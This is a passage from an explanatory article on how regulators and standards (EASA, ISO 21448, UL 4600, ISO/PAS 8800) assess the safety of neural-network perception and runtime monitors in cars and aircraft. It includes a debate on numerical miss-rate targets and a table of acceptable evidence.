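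Binding requirements are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it would not cover an aircraft that taxis without human supervision. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

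In a paper for a meeting of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions for a company seeking approval, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the company detects data drift and declining performance after deployment. Detecting drift and decline is closer to tracking an SPI than to raising an alarm on a single image. EASA also asks whether the expected human role is realistic and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. If the fallback is to alert the pilot, the company would have to show that the pilot can respond within the lead time.

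*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's approach depends on a definition of the ODD, but developers get no further guidance on how to write one. If an ODD permits "light rain" without a limit in millimetres an hour, nobody can say whether an ODD monitor's alarm at 3 mm an hour is false.

### Do numerical targets make sense for a neural network?

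Safety engineers disagree about how far to trust a figure such as the 1.5% miss rate. Sceptics can point to the way aviation treats software. A worn part fails at random, so a failure rate describes it well, but a design fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. ISO acknowledges that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, though it addresses them with separate measures. On the sceptics' view, a network fails in certain scenes, so a rate such as one failure in 1,000 hours depends on how often the car encounters them.

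This objection is right about what the rate depends on, but the rate is still meaningful. If a car meets the difficult scenes at a stable frequency, the network's fixed weaknesses produce a stable failure rate. As with Popov and Strigini's formula, that rate holds only for a given network and mix of conditions.

The limits of testing are a stronger reason for doubt. A claimed miss rate of one in a million has to rest on assumptions, such as independent failures, so it can seem more precise than the evidence justifies. An assessor would learn more from the assumptions than from the rate.

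Weaknesses can also go unnoticed in a structured argument. A required miss rate would have ruled out the fuzzy monitor that Salvi and colleagues judged protective. Without numbers, readers also can't tell whether the injuries a monitor prevents outweigh those its needless stops cause.

ISO 21448 permits qualitative and quantitative criteria, and the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on the role of each. How much each should count depends on the size of the rate. For the car's 1.5%, a company could collect 200 dangerous violations, so it should have to measure the rate. For the aircraft's one in 10,000, an assessor has to rely more on the qualitative argument, and the target mainly shows how much the company is asking the assessor to take on trust.

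### What an assessor could accept

None of the public summaries contains a checklist for perception monitors. The table applies each document's aims to the car's limits or, for EASA, to a comparable claim about an aircraft.

| Document | Evidence that could support the claim | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Miss and false-alarm rates for each known triggering condition, and long drives to look for unknown ones | A single average over all conditions |
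| UL 4600 | A safety case that traces misses and needless stops to injuries, with SPIs based on audited drives | SPIs that count only what the monitor flagged |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A justified metric and threshold, with error rates measured on data not used to build the network or the monitor | An AUROC without a threshold |
| EASA guidance | Results throughout the declared operating conditions, including abnormal ones, linked to the aircraft's safety assessment | A pilot as the fallback, without evidence that the pilot can respond in time |

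The same 200 violations could serve as evidence under all three road-vehicle documents if they cover the relevant conditions in realistic proportions. A carmaker that follows a voluntary standard may not need an outside assessor to review the evidence unless a regulator or customer requires it, whereas an aircraft maker needs an authority's approval before its system can enter service.
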